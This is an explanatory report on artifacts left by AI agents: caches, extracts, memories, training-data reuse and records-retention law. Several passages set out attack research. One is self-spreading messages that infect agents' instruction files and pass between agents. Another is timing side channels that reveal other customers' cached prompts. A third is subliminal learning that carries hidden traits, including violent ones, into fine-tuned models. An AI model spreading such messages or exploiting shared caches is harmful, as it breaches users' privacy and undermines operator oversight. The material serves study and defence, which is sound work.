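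Epidemiologists measure a disease's spread by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The same arithmetic works for messages between agents. If each infected agent reaches k others, and each of those has a probability p of adopting the message and becoming able to pass it on, then R = k × p. The message spreads exponentially at first if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same condition for spread as each agent having to meet more than 1/p others.

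Suppose, using invented numbers, that every infected agent reaches four others and half of them adopt the message. R is then 2, and one infected agent leads to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 new ones over five rounds, for a total of 63 including the first. If a warning cuts the probability of adoption to 10%, R falls to 0.4 and the outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 agents, including the first. The effect is similar if the probability stays at 50% but each agent reaches only one other, since R is then 0.5 and the outbreak averages two agents.

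At the measured rates, a message in the instruction file needs about two contacts per agent to keep spreading (1/0.55 ≈ 1.8), and a message in another file needs about six. These thresholds assume that each contact is an equally susceptible agent that has not yet encountered the message, which would be untrue of many contacts in a real network.

An artifact with a low reproduction number (R) can still be harmful. The PyPI package presumably had an R of zero, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any of the 15 systems passed it on. It reached all 15 in one step because a registry serves everyone at once.

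### What stopped the spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the simplest defence, a paragraph in the instruction file warning of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", was also the most effective. It made agents almost completely immune, and it still worked when the researchers optimised new messages against it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its own instruction file.

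Some models resisted the messages without being warned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the message from its own instruction file and alerted the other agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But more capable models were not reliably more resistant. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible to the action messages as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

Agents with work to do were harder to infect than idle ones, mostly because infected agents focused on their project files and forgot to pass the message on. Agents also became more suspicious when the prompt described the conversation as taking place on a social network. When the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, none of the messages produced by their usual method spread, because other posts diluted them and reposts diluted them further. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional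 computer virus, a script that overwrote the instruction file directly. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but no sign that any had been very successful.

The test conditions otherwise favoured the spread of the messages. Agents mostly had little to do when they started, the software connected them to a partner automatically, and they could talk for ten turns or more. The researchers had also optimised the messages for the two models they used most. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, and note that an attacker who gets into one agent on a shared machine usually doesn't need to spread to the others.

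Such a message would be hard to recall if it became established. As agents retold the ideas in their own words, some changed beyond recognition but kept spreading. One began as a case for American dominance and, several meetings later, had become a document about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. A search for the original wording would have missed it. Cleaning one agent at a time may not work either, because the remaining infected agents can pass the message back. Most of them would have to be reset at about the same time. An administrator could do that for one company's agents, but agents that meet on the open internet have many owners.

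## Caches and derived datasets

Resetting an agent clears its memory and instruction files but doesn't remove every copy of what the agent has processed. Some copies are in caches, which software keeps to avoid repeating work. Others are in derived data, such as the late-payers agent's CSV export and the table of average delays. Even when the software works as designed, a cache can disclose what someone else sent or keep a withdrawn fact in use, and an extract can outlast the rules that protected its source.

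### Four kinds of cache

| Cache | What it stores | Who usually shares it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache | The model's intermediate calculations for the start of a prompt | Users in one organisation or workspace | Minutes to hours after the last use |
| Answer cache | Questions with their finished answers | Any group the operator chooses, sometimes all customers | When the operator's time limit runs out |
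| Search or vector index | Word lists, embeddings or search results, usually with the text or its address | Everyone who can search it | Often only when somebody rebuilds it |
| Fetched files | Copies of web pages, packages and documents | Programs under one account, or users of one service | Depends on the software, and sometimes never |

A key-value cache stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, that the model calculates for each token in a prompt and needs again when it processes later text. If the next request starts with exactly the same text, the server can reuse them and compute only the rest. Agents benefit greatly because a harness may resend a long conversation at every step. At OpenAI's usual rates, saving the start of a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal price, and each reuse costs 0.1 times. Over ten requests, the shared opening therefore costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times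 the normal price of processing it once, instead of 10 times.

If the late-payers agent prints billing rows, numbers computed from those rows go into the provider's cache. For its current models, OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes or 12 hours, depending on the setting, and at most 24 hours. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives minimum lifetimes of five minutes or one hour, and each use restarts the clock. Anthropic holds this data only in memory. According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, its Azure service usually clears entries after five to ten idle minutes, but extended retention can last 24 hours. All three companies keep a separate cache for each customer. OpenAI and Anthropic offer no way to clear a cache by hand, so a user who notices billing rows in a conversation can only stop sending them and wait for the cache to expire.

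An answer cache, often called a semantic cache, stores finished replies. It turns each question into an embedding and, if that embedding is close enough to a stored one, returns the stored reply without calling the model. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) notes that operators often share such caches between customers to save more computation. *Local-Splitter* (2026) describes a more cautious design for coding agents, which tend to repeat questions like "explain this file". The design keeps a separate cache for each workspace on the user's own machine and lets answers expire, because the code changes. An example in Microsoft's *llm-semantic-cache-store policy* keeps answers for only 60 seconds and separates them by subscription.

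A search index lists which documents contain which words, and a vector index stores an embedding for each passage, usually with the passage itself. An agent can find text in an index after somebody has deleted the original, though people rarely think of an index as a copy. If the company's office assistant has indexed the shared folder, passages from a deleted late-payers report may stay searchable until the assistant next updates its index.

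Agents also save the web pages and packages they download. A program can check with the web server whether a page has changed and download it again only if so. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) reports a live test in which only 11.3% of servers confirmed that a page was unchanged. Without that confirmation, the program has to download the page again or guess whether its copy is still good.

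### How response times disclose what others sent

A reply starts sooner when the server can reuse a key-value cache. If several customers share the cache, one of them can send a text and judge from the delay whether another sent it recently. Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025).

The researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then sent another that began with the first 4,750 of those letters and measured the time until the first token of the reply. They collected 250 such times, and 250 more for prompts that nobody had sent before. Because the letters were random, an accidental match was practically impossible. They concluded that a provider was caching prompts only if chance would produce such a large difference between the two sets of times less than once in 100 million tests. They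 ran the comparison first within one account, then between accounts in one organisation, and finally between unrelated customers.

The researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. Anthropic, the eighth, shared caches only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. OpenAI did the same for the chat model tested, but it shared an embedding model's cache among all customers, a problem it fixed before the researchers published. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them.

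Detecting a known text is much easier than recovering an unknown one. To reconstruct a prompt, an attacker would have to guess it token by token, and after one wrong guess no later token can match. Each guess also enters the cache, so a second measurement may only detect the attacker's own first guess. Gu and colleagues couldn't make such an attack work in practice. They think it may be easier with a standard prompt that has gaps for personal details, because the attacker then has to guess only the details. A stranger could not realistically guess 40,000 billing rows in the right order, but might find out whether a company had recently put a particular customer's name into a known template.

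Most providers now separate caches by customer, but this fails if they can't tell the customers apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its users' requests on to many providers. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept accounts separate when Fahey used them directly, but not through OpenRouter, because the gateway signed in with its own credentials and its users looked like one organisation. Groq served every test request from one user using cached text that another had sent, and OpenAI did so in 4.8% of cases. An attacker did not need to time the replies from these two providers, since both report how many tokens came from the cache. The separation returned when users supplied their own provider credentials.

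A company that runs an agent for many clients under one account is in the same position as OpenRouter. OpenAI now lets such a company assign a separate cache key to each client, which helps prevent one client from probing for another's text. The company has to set these keys itself because OpenAI knows only the account.

How well the timing method works also depends on how busy the server is. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured the gap between cached and uncached requests relative to the normal variation in response times. On a server with real users, the gap fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs began sending extra requests. Tests on a quiet server can therefore overstate the risk. But a busy server is not a reliable defence, because the measurement used in *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) still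 worked at up to half of a server's capacity.

Sun and Xiao also explain that delaying a cached reply until it looks like an uncached one isn't enough, because the server still saves time, which shortens the wait for requests in the queue and reveals the saving. They recommend a separate cache for each group of users who may see one another's data. This loses some speed, though perhaps not much. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) estimates that a provider could keep 93% of the benefit by sharing the common opening of prompts and caching the rest separately. The estimate assumes that the common opening contains nothing that identifies a customer, and according to Sun and Xiao, anything that stays shared can still be detected.

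### Old answers to new questions

An answer cache can return a reply that was correct when stored but is now wrong. Mansoor and colleagues collected web pages for about 8,000 questions, fetched them again at intervals of up to a week, and simulated several caches. With answers up to a day old, between 5.2% and 14.9% of the replies from three earlier cache designs relied on a page that had since changed. These figures overstate the share of wrong answers, because even a new banner counts as a change. A language model compared 396 pairs of old and new pages and classified only 34.3% of the changes as affecting the answer.

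Their own design, FreshCache, sets the time limit according to how quickly a subject changes. It assigns each class of question a half-life h, the time after which half of the relevant pages have changed. The fitted values are 3 hours for live scores and prices, 15 hours for financial and other news, and 16 days for company and policy facts. For a stored answer of age t, FreshCache estimates the probability that it is out of date as

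P = 1 − 2^(−1.5t/h)

and reuses the answer only if P is at most 10%. The factor of 1.5 reflects an assumption that answers go out of date faster than single pages. Solving for t gives a limit of about one tenth of the half-life, so the cache can reuse a news answer for an hour and a half and a policy answer for about 39 hours. This rule cut the share of outdated replies to 3.3%, and a version with a trained prediction model cut it to 0.1%.

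A cached answer can be up to date and still contain data the person asking isn't allowed to see. Suppose a finance employee asks the company's assistant how much a certain customer owes. Ten minutes later, a salesperson with no access to billing data asks the same question. A cache that compares only the questions would return the stored figure without a new database query, so the database's access rules would not be applied.

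*Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cache that also compares the conditions under which an answer is safe to reuse, such as the asker's authorisation and the evidence behind the answer. For each condition, the software looks for the best match in the new request, and it averages the mismatches into a risk score. A low average can hide a dangerous mismatch. If nine conditions match perfectly and only the authorisation fails, the average is just 0.1. The software therefore checks separately for contradictions and never reuses an answer directly if it finds one. Borderline cases can go to a slower check, and otherwise the model writes a new answer. The safeguard depends on the software recognising that authorisation has changed. Keeping a separate cache for each group of people with the same rights is cruder but relies less on detecting such changes.

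### A corrected refund policy

Time limits don't help when somebody corrects a fact soon after the software stores it. FreshCache would keep using an answer about a policy for up to 39 hours, even if the company withdrew the policy after ten minutes. *PLACEMEM* (Ganguly, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that stores an outdated refund policy and later receives the correct one. Replacing the sentence in the agent's memory is easy, but the agent may already have written a summary of the old policy, and other software may have indexed that summary or saved computations for it.

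PlaceMem, a system that Ganguly published in July 2026, stores each memory as a "capsule" containing its text, origin, validity period, and links to whatever depends on it, including saved computations. Suppose a new policy cuts the refund period from 30 days to 14. When somebody withdraws the 30-day capsule, PlaceMem follows its links to a summary that depends on it, then to the summary's index entry, and so on, marking each item as unusable. The agent then can't pick the old summary just because it loads quickly.

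Ganguly tested invalidation on 48 turns of customer support, coding and research. The system reused outdated material 17 times after corrections with invalidation switched off, and never with it on. With it on, handling the corrections took about a millisecond on average. A simulated program replaced the language model in this test, so the response times are weak evidence of how fast a real service would be.

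In another test, Ganguly asked a small real model 27 questions after corrections under each condition. The model gave the corrected answer every time with invalidation and never without it. A simpler system that supplied the current text and reused no saved computation was also right every time, but took 36 milliseconds to start replying, compared with 21 for PlaceMem. Invalidation therefore makes it safe to reuse saved computation for speed, but an agent that starts from the current text each time doesn't need it for accuracy.

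Ordinary key-value caches are less exposed to this problem than Ganguly's example might suggest, because they require an exact match. A prompt with the 14-day policy can't reuse computations that follow the 30-day sentence. The old policy comes back only if something, such as a summary that nobody updated, still puts the old text into the prompt. Summaries, indexes and answer caches therefore need more attention after a correction than the provider's key-value cache, which will expire within a day or so.

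The approach also requires someone to record the links. If the support agent wrote its summary to an ordinary file, PlaceMem would have no link to follow. Rosen and Rosen would have each artifact list the inputs used to make it and state whether it is current or superseded and where it applies. Stating where it applies is useful for a refund policy, because a correction for Germany shouldn't invalidate the policy for Switzerland. They want the system to rebuild whatever depended on the old version, whereas PlaceMem only stops the agent from reusing it. Rebuilding takes more work, but without it the agent has no summary.

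### What an extract loses

The late-payers CSV file has the same weakness as an unrecorded summary, because nothing connects it to the billing database. Suppose the database hides bank details from sales staff, records every query in an audit log, and deletes a customer's data three years after the customer leaves. The database software enforces these rules, so they don't apply to the 40,000 rows the agent copies into the file.

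| Control | In the database | In the CSV file |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | The software checks each query and can hide certain rows or columns | Anyone who can open the file can read everything in it |
| Audit log | An entry for each query, with the account and time | Normally no record of who opens or copies the file |
| Deletion date | A scheduled job removes old rows | No date and no job |
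| Corrections | The next query returns the new value | The old value stays |

The database's audit log records the export as one query from the finance employee's account. It doesn't record anyone opening the exported file afterward, no matter how many people do.

A missing deletion date on an extract is hard to notice. Three years after a customer leaves, a company's database deletes the customer's rows on schedule, and the company can show this to an auditor. But the same rows remain in a CSV file on an employee's laptop, and the deletion job can't flag the missed copy because it has no list of extracts.

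The effect of the nightly refresh job depends on how its script saves the data, and nobody has read that script. If it overwrites the file each night, deletions and corrections in the database reach the file within a day. If it saves a new dated file each night, the company will have 365 extracts after a year, with 14.6 million rows in total.

Summarised data can still be harmful. If a customer in the table of average delays has only one invoice, their average is the delay on that invoice, so the summary contains the original value. Someone who finds the table a year later also might not know which of the two due-date columns the agent used.

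A fixed extract lets a colleague check the report against the figures the agent used, even if the database has since changed. The extract needs a record of its query, date and source, as well as a deletion date no later than the one that applied to the original rows in the database.

### Traits passed on through training data

A company with thousands of transcripts from a capable agent may want to use them to fine-tune a cheaper model, which means training it further on chosen examples. The training set is derived data, and the company would presumably remove passwords, customer names and bad answers before using it. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this filtering can be insufficient, because a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that doesn't mention them.

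Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026, according to Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. As its headline suggests, the traits can include violent tendencies. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design, which has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
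2. They discard every reply that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number lists per training set and asked the model 50 questions 100 times each. Before training, their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share rose to 50.4% in one setup and 97.9% in another.

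The effect depended heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often the student mentioned wolves under different training and test system prompts. Each row uses the training setting that worked best when the two prompts were the same.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
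| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In each column, the student mentioned wolves most often when the test prompt matched the training prompt. With a different prompt, the effect largely disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, and only if that addition was neither too small nor too large. The effect never appeared when dolphins were the favourite animal, or in a Llama model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

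That is only partly reassuring. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Companies also commonly fine-tune models with LoRA, and they would probably use the same system prompt in training and in operation, the condition under which Nief and colleagues saw the strongest effect.

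A trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both come from the same base model. One possible reason is that training a model to favour certain numbers also makes it favour unrelated words linked to those numbers in its weights. Models with different origins would not share these links. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. Transcripts of office work are closer to those questions than lists of numbers are, so switching to another base model lowers the risk without removing it.

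Researchers can also strengthen the effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) biased the teacher by altering its internal activity directly instead of using a prompt. Students then picked up the bias far more reliably and came to favour specific multi-word phrases, which the prompt-based method hadn't achieved.

A company that trains models on stored transcripts needs to track lineage as part of quality control, recording which model produced each example and with which instructions and memory files. After filtering, nobody can tell from a list of numbers or a set of billing queries that the model that produced it had an odd instruction or a planted memory. Because inspecting the data isn't enough, the company also has to test the behavior of any model trained on it.

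### Model collapse

An older concern is that training on model output lowers a model's quality. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each of several successive models on the previous one's output. They observed what they called model collapse, in which rare content disappeared first and later generations produced repetitive nonsense.

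Chance alone can remove a rare pattern from the data. If one in 1,000 customers pays in an unusual way, a random sample of 1,000 customers has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including none of them. A model trained on that sample can't learn the pattern, so its output won't contain it, and neither will the next training set built from that output.

The steepest decline occurred when each generation of models trained only on the previous one's output, which few developers would choose to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. But Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that, for simpler statistical models, even a small fixed share of generated data can prevent a larger training set from giving better results. Developers now routinely train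 on model output that they have selected or checked, so generated data in itself is no longer the main worry.

An organisation that replaces its real data with generated data still faces this danger. Suppose the finance department trains a forecasting model on payment delays that its agent estimated, and then deletes the invoices. It can no longer check the estimates or recover the data on unusual customers. Yet it can't keep every invoice forever, because the database deletes old rows for good reason. So before real records are deleted, the department has to decide which ones it needs and is allowed to keep.

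## What records management says about keeping and discarding

Records managers decide what to keep by asking what an organisation may later have to prove. An invoice, whether on paper or in a database, is worth keeping because it shows that a customer owed money on a certain date. The same test works for much of what an agent leaves behind, though the rules were written mostly with employees in mind.

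### From evidence to destruction

The international standard for records management is ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), usually called ISO 15489-1. It defines a record as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, either to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. A record also needs metadata, or data about its context, such as who made it and for what work. The late-payers CSV file has a name, a date and an owner, but nothing connecting it to the report.

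In practice, the method has four steps:

1. The organisation looks at an activity and decides what evidence of it somebody will need.
2. It assigns each record to a class, such as customer invoices or finance reports.
3. It keeps the record for as long as the retention schedule requires for that class.
4. It then destroys the record or transfers it to an archive, and documents what it did.

For example, a schedule entry might read "Finance reports: keep for six years after the end of the financial year, then delete." A company whose financial year is the calendar year would delete a report from March 2026 at the end of 2032. The entry needs a starting point as well as a period, because otherwise two employees could calculate different deletion dates for the same report.

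ISO calls the last step in managing a record "disposition" and expects a written authority for it. Destruction means removing a record "beyond any possible reconstruction", which is hard to do when a file has copies in backups and search indexes. Organisations usually prove destruction with a log entry that records what they destroyed, when, and under which rule. With that entry, an organisation can show an auditor that it deleted a file on schedule and not because someone was about to ask for it.

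ISO 15489-1 contains concepts and principles but no retention periods, which depend on the law and the organisation's needs. Its method is therefore easier to judge where someone has applied it to AI in detail.

### The National Archives memorandum

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) approves the schedules under which federal agencies may destroy records. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memorandum dated 21 August, explains how existing law applies to prompts, outputs, logs and software.

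Information becomes a federal record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and preserves it, or should preserve it, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the information it contains. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. NARA tells agencies to decide whether material is a record by considering whether they used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into their systems or controlled it, and whether they need it for any other business or legal reason.

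*NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)*, a blog post by the records software company Qflow, simplifies four of these factors into a test in which a single "yes" makes something a record. The memorandum treats the factors as circumstances to weigh. For example, a prompt is likely to be a record if an agency system has captured and saved it and someone has also circulated it or used it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. NARA suggests that an agency may have to keep the prompts it used to search its files for a freedom-of-information request, because it might later have to explain the search in court.

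Outputs follow the same logic. An employee who asks a chatbot some preliminary questions for a white paper and then changes topic has probably created no record, even if the system logged the answers. If she saves an answer in an agency system and uses it for the paper, the answer is probably a record. It then belongs to the same class as it would without AI, so a report that a model wrote follows the schedule for reports.

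An audit trail, a log of a user's queries and results, can change status even if its content stays the same. It is likely a personal file if an employee keeps it only to refresh her memory. An agency can log everyone's use of an AI system without turning the log into a record. But if the security department extracts one employee's entries for an investigation, those entries become part of the case file and follow the schedule for case files.

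Text that only the provider holds may not be an agency record. NARA says that an agency has not necessarily "received" what ChatGPT or Claude passively retains until someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system for official purposes. This sensibly limits an agency's filing duties, but it leaves a gap if an AI agent's only transcript is on the provider's servers. An agency that needs the transcript to explain a decision has to capture it before the provider deletes it.

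### Transitory and intermediary records

An agency may discard non-records without NARA's approval. It needs an approved schedule to discard records, and the memorandum identifies two classes of short-lived records. A transitory record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for any financial or legal obligation. An intermediary record is one the agency uses to create a later record.

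The schedule behind these classes, NARA's *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), is stricter than the memorandum's summary. Neither class may contain anything the agency needs to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". An intermediary record must also exist solely to create a later record. The agency destroys the intermediary record when the final record is created or updated, or when the intermediary record is no longer needed for business, whichever is later. NARA gives the example of files waiting to be uploaded to another system.

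The schedule does not treat extracts as transitory if their content differs so much from the source that they are effectively new data files. An agency has to write its own rule for those, presumably because it can't assume that the original database still contains the same information.

"No longer needed" is a weak deadline for destroying records when nobody is checking. The Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022, updated August 2026) adds a note that staff must destroy transitory records within 180 days of creation. A program can enforce that limit, but it can't easily tell when a person has stopped needing a file.

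### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. In each case, a person asks for something and receives text, so someone usually knows the text exists.

An appendix matches administrative records to existing schedules. It covers records of buying, designing, testing, maintaining and auditing AI software and of training staff, as well as system and access logs that an agency has captured and used. Some of this would apply to AI agents. For instance, code that an agency writes or commissions for its AI use is likely to be a record. But the memorandum never mentions AI agents, and it doesn't directly address memories that a model writes for its own later use or jobs that keep running after a session.

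NARA acknowledges another gap, in the rules for training data. Copies of agency records used to train AI are likely to be records themselves, but the general schedules don't authorise destroying data that an agency manages separately for training. An agency that collected thousands of agent transcripts to fine-tune a cheaper model would need its own approved schedule before it could delete them. NARA is considering an update.

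### The late-payers artifacts, classified

NARA's tests bind only federal agencies, but any company can borrow them. The table applies them to the late-payers example.

| Artifact | Likely class | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Record, because colleagues use it | When the period for finance reports ends |
| CSV export | Intermediary, if it only feeds the report | After the report is finished or updated, unless someone still needs the file |
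| Table of average delays | Intermediary, if it only feeds the report; otherwise a new data file | With the export, or under a rule of its own |
| Script | Probably a record, because it shows how the agent calculated the averages | With the last report that depends on it |
| Memory note | Unclear | When it is wrong or no longer useful, with a copy kept if a decision depended on it |
| Nightly job: settings | Record while the company relies on the job | With the reports the job refreshed |
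| Nightly job: success messages | Transitory | Within 180 days |
| Transcript on the laptop | Non-record until somebody uses it as evidence | At a fixed date, unless somebody has used it |
| Model provider's copy of the conversation | Not the company's record unless it downloads it | When the provider's retention period ends |
| Cached charting library | Non-record | At any time |

The export's class depends on whether anyone acts on the report. If the finance department withdraws a customer's credit because of it, the figures become evidence for that decision and neither of the short-lived classes fits. The company would then have to keep the relevant figures with the report, but it would hardly need all 40,000 rows to justify a decision about one customer. If nobody acts on the report, the export is no longer needed once the report is finished. The refresh job makes deletion more urgent,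 because each update of the report makes the previous night's export unnecessary. If the script saves dated files, all but the latest are overdue for deletion.

The memory note is the hardest case, but it seems safer to treat it as a record once a decision has depended on it. Nobody circulated the note, and it works like the notes people write to refresh their own memory, which NARA usually treats as personal files. But that exemption is meant for notes that serve one person's convenience. The agent's note is part of a company system, and later sessions may rely on it for work that other people use. If the company treats the note as a record and someone corrects it, the company would keep the old wording long enough to explain reports that relied on it. It would store that wording outside the folder from which the agent loads its memories.

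The running job doesn't fit any class because it is an activity, not recorded information. A retention schedule can set how long to keep the job's settings and logs, but it can't determine whether the job should still be running. Somebody has to set an end date for the job separately.

### Duties to delete

In Europe, a non-record that contains personal data is still subject to deletion duties. Under the storage limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no general time limit, so the organisation has to set its own and be able to justify it.

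People also have the right to ask an organisation to erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data for the original purpose. The organisation may still keep what it needs to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to bring or defend a legal claim.

Suppose one of the late payers is a self-employed plumber who closes her account and asks the company to erase her data. Tax law may require the company to keep her invoices in the billing system for years, but that gives it no obvious reason to keep the same rows in a CSV file on a laptop. The company has to justify each copy separately, and it can't do that if it doesn't know the agent made one.

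### Duties to keep

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to record events automatically while they operate. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

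These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that are already regulated, such as medical devices. The late-payers agent would probably fall outside the rules as long as it only reports on unpaid invoices, but it could fall within them if the company used it to score the creditworthiness of individual customers.

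The GDPR and the AI Act conflict less than it might seem, because a log can show what a system did without repeating the data it handled. An entry recording that the agent exported 40,000 rows at 14:05, with the query and the account, helps to trace the export without storing the customers' names. Many agent transcripts record both the actions and the data, so a company that keeps them as its event log also keeps every billing row the agent printed.

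Safety monitoring is a newer reason to keep data. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for customers used to having nothing stored. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic considers this essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. OpenAI was previewing a safety system for business customers that works without retention, so it's unclear how much data such monitoring needs. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests relied on stored transcripts, which is an argument for keeping some data.

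A legal hold can override the whole schedule. Under US case law, a company facing a lawsuit must suspend its routine destruction of documents and preserve whatever is relevant, even without a court order. If a customer sued over the late-payers report, the company would have to stop the nightly job from overwriting the export, because each run destroys the previous day's figures.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

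In 2025, a legal hold in a lawsuit against OpenAI covered the conversations of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the case. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. It wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence that the model reproduced its articles, and in January 2025 it and other publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting the logs.

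Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion, as her *Order* (2025) recounts. On 13 May, she ordered the company to keep separately, until further notice, any output logs it would normally have deleted.

OpenAI objected that the deleted conversations could add little to the tens of billions it already had, and that the plaintiffs were speculating at the expense of users' privacy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of 16 May. Wang declined to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein found it permissible to infer that some people delete their chats because they have used the model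 to infringe copyright. That is a reason to preserve the deleted chats, since a sample of only the remaining ones could understate the infringement.

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and to customers of the API, the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company normally removes deleted chats and API content within 30 days. It now had to keep them in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could access. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose data OpenAI never stores.

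The hold therefore affected agents too. If the late-payers agent had used OpenAI's API that summer without a zero-retention agreement, any billing rows it printed would have gone into the held data. The finance employee and the company could not have had those rows removed, even though neither was involved in the lawsuit.

The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The order doesn't explain this exception, but the GDPR or similar laws apply in those places. OpenAI also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers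 had identified, wherever the users were.

The first evidence the publishers received predated the months covered by the order. In January 2026, Stein confirmed that OpenAI had to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026). OpenAI had sampled them from December 2022 to November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, and put off deciding on sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

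The two sides still disagree about what the missing logs would have shown. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI continued to delete logs after the May order and had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample. They ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI replied in August that the request mischaracterises events and rests on routine practices in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). In October, it told the court that its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports. That is about one per 833,000 chats, but the figure is reliable only if the sample is sound.

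The main question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, was still open in November 2026. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) expected Stein to take it up soon without a trial.

### Classifying artifacts as fast as agents make them

NARA leaves each agency to decide what counts as a record, which may be too much to ask of agency staff. An official told reporters that AI had more than 3.4 million users across the US government in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Each user could create several possible records a day, and most have never thought of pasting text into a memo as a records decision. Qflow argues that NARA has replaced a storage problem with a judgment problem, which is harder because people have to make the judgments. Agents make this problem worse because they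 create files that nobody looks at.

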